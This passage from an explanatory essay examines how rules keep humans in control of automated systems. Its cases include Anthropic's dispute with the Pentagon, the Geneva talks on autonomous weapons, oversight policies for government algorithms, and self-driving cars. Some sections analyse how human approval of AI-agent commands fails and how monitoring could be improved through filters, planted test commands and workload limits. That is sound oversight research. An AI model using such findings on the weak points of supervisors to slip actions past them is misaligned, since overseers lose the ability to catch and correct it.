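The June memorandum on military AI makes a similar refusal harder for the next supplier. Small Wars Journal reports that contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy. They must buy from several suppliers too, and if those suppliers' models are interchangeable, the military can ignore any one supplier's terms.

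Anthropic kept its promise despite considerable harm to itself, but the promise covered only its own product. The Pentagon lost access to Claude on the terms it wanted, but it could still build autonomous weapons with someone else's software. Anthropic's terms also did not guarantee careful human judgment in the uses they allowed. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate the strikes on Iran, and Anthropic's rules would have allowed a person to approve each strike while barely looking at it.

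### What Geneva decided

An international treaty would bind the buyer whichever supplier it chose. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. At a conference that ended on November 21, 2026, they told a group of experts to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

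Most participating governments wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the wording was weakened on the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on hallway reports about closed meetings, but the final text matches his account.

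Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a failure and regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a task and a deadline, but the states haven't agreed what the instrument must prohibit or how much human control it must require. Any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

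A veto protects whatever rule already exists. Airliners are already required to have at least two pilots, so a veto over changes to that rule preserves human control. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a veto instead preserves each government's freedom to build them, because no treaty on them exists.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves. Military pressure can evidently weaken a binding treaty as well as a minister's pledge, though states leave a treaty publicly and after a notice period.

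### A person present without control

A rule can also last for decades while protecting very little. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of the software governments use in decisions such as whom to detain before trial. Some policies forbid purely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and some require the human input to be meaningful.

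Green found little evidence that people can do what oversight policies ask of them. In the studies he cites, people often defer to bad advice from software, and when they overrule it, they frequently make the decision worse. He also argues that oversight rules do harm by making faulty software look acceptable, since an agency can point to the official who signs off. He wants agencies to justify using the software at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

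DiNapoli also objects to the military's phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, and because whether someone is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a distance. He wants the Pentagon to replace the phrase with a test of meaningful human control that also counts decisions made during a weapon's development.

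Green's evidence comes mostly from courts and public agencies, where an official compares one prediction with another, but the objection holds well beyond those settings. People may be better at noticing a plainly destructive command or a truck in the road than at comparing predictions. Even so, Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands they were shown, and the Patriot crew approved the shot that brought down the Tornado.

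A nominal supervisor can also be useful to a company. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her 2019 article of that name examines the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on operators' errors, although confusing instruments had contributed.

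Uber's crash in Tempe fits part of Elish's description, since prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, though an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. Her idea still suggests a reason why some promises last. A company that needs somebody to be legally responsible has an incentive to keep a person in the seat, whether or not that person can control anything.

### When the rule blocks a safer machine

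One objection to rigid rules is that they keep people in control after a machine has become safer. The crash over Überlingen happened partly because pilots were still allowed to follow a controller instead of the collision-avoidance system. A rule that a pilot must always fly the last hundred feet by hand would make automatic landing in fog illegal.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm that permanently requiring a human driver could cause. If people had driven Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles at the injury-crash rate the company estimates for human drivers, about 840 more vehicles would have been in crashes with a reported injury. Without Waymo's adjustment for crashes that are never reported to the police, the figure is about 510. Either number is large enough to make such a requirement hard to defend on safety grounds.

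Rules become outdated when they rely on a proxy for safety, as the FAA's did when it used an airliner's weight to decide whether the plane needed a flight engineer. The workload test that replaced it let a manufacturer remove the engineer, but the manufacturer still had to prove that two people could do the job. That approach answers both complaints better than a fixed headcount does, provided the test measures what supervisors actually notice.

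### Keeping supervisors useful

One common remedy is to ask for approval less often and save it for serious decisions. Psychologists have good reason to expect this to help, because people overlook things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than single commands, though for reasons that may have little to do with danger.

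Filtering requests before a person reviews them can stop more dangerous actions, but blocking everything the filter flags can stop even more. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who reads every request and catches 14% of the dangerous ones stops one or two. If a filter passes on only 50 suspicious actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, and the person catches about half of those nine, as Yan's volunteers did with filtered requests, the person stops four or five. A company that blocked all 50 would stop nine, but it would also block 41 harmless actions. The person's main contribution is to let harmless actions through, so human approval is worth adding where wrongly blocking an action would cause serious problems, or where the person knows something that the filter doesn't.

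Planted errors are probably the most valuable remedy, because they measure a loss of attention that would otherwise go unrecorded. Airports already add images of guns and knives to X-rays of ordinary bags and record whether screeners notice. Planted items also mean that people see what they are looking for more often. A software company could plant a harmless command that looks destructive, as Anthropic's study did, and an air-defence unit could insert a false track during an exercise.

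The results are reliable only with enough trials. By the 3/n rule, a supervisor who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing one error in ten. Supervisors may also learn to recognize planted errors. Planting errors on a public road is too dangerous, so a company would have to use a simulator or a closed track, where people know they are being tested and probably pay more attention.

Limits on workload are simpler to enforce. If a proper check of a military target takes half an hour, five analysts working 12-hour days can check 120 targets a day, and a list of 1,000 takes more than eight days. With a limit in place, a commander who wants the list checked in three days has to choose openly between finding more analysts, shortening the list, and accepting less thorough checks.

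Counting hours is a cruder measure for people who mostly watch. After the Tempe crash, Uber capped time behind the wheel at four hours a shift. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that volunteers watching a clock-like dial for occasional jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. Driving is more varied than watching a dial, but four hours is still a long time to watch for something to go wrong.

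### Deciding in advance what would justify less control

A government or company could also write down, before it has results to defend, what evidence would let it loosen a promise. The document would specify the action and conditions it covers, the allowed failure rate, who runs the tests, and what would bring back the old rule.

Tesla estimated that human drivers would have nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, or 2.9 per million. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that a driverless robotaxi fleet had at most half that rate could require about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash, or allow one in 3.3 million miles or two in 4.3 million. The cars would have to drive those miles without a supervisor, so the first stage would need a small fleet in an easy area. It would also need earlier evidence, such as Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without its operators.

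The regulator has to choose one of these tests beforehand. A fleet exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one of them by luck. If the company may restart the count after each software update and report only its best run, the fleet has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Meta already applies a simple version of such a rule by requiring 60 incident-free days before a type of AI-written change can skip human review. Counting changes would be better than counting days, because 60 incident-free days put the upper bound on the incident rate at 1% if there were 300 changes, but at 10% if there were only 30.

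Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon lacked a criterion of this kind. Anthropic objected that AI is "not yet" reliable enough, which implies that some level of reliability would satisfy it, but the company doesn't appear to have published that level. A contract could have set a maximum rate of wrong targets and had the Pentagon's testing office measure the actual rate. Hegseth might well have refused that too, since he objected to a supplier setting any limits on lawful use.

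Criteria also need an expiry date, or a temporary exception can last 40 years, as the Citation exemptions did. The June memorandum sets a time limit for exceptions involving suppliers. An agency that wants to keep a contractor who has broken the policy needs a waiver, which can last no more than a year, and must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers. Directive 3000.09 sets no time limit on waivers that let autonomous weapons skip the senior review.
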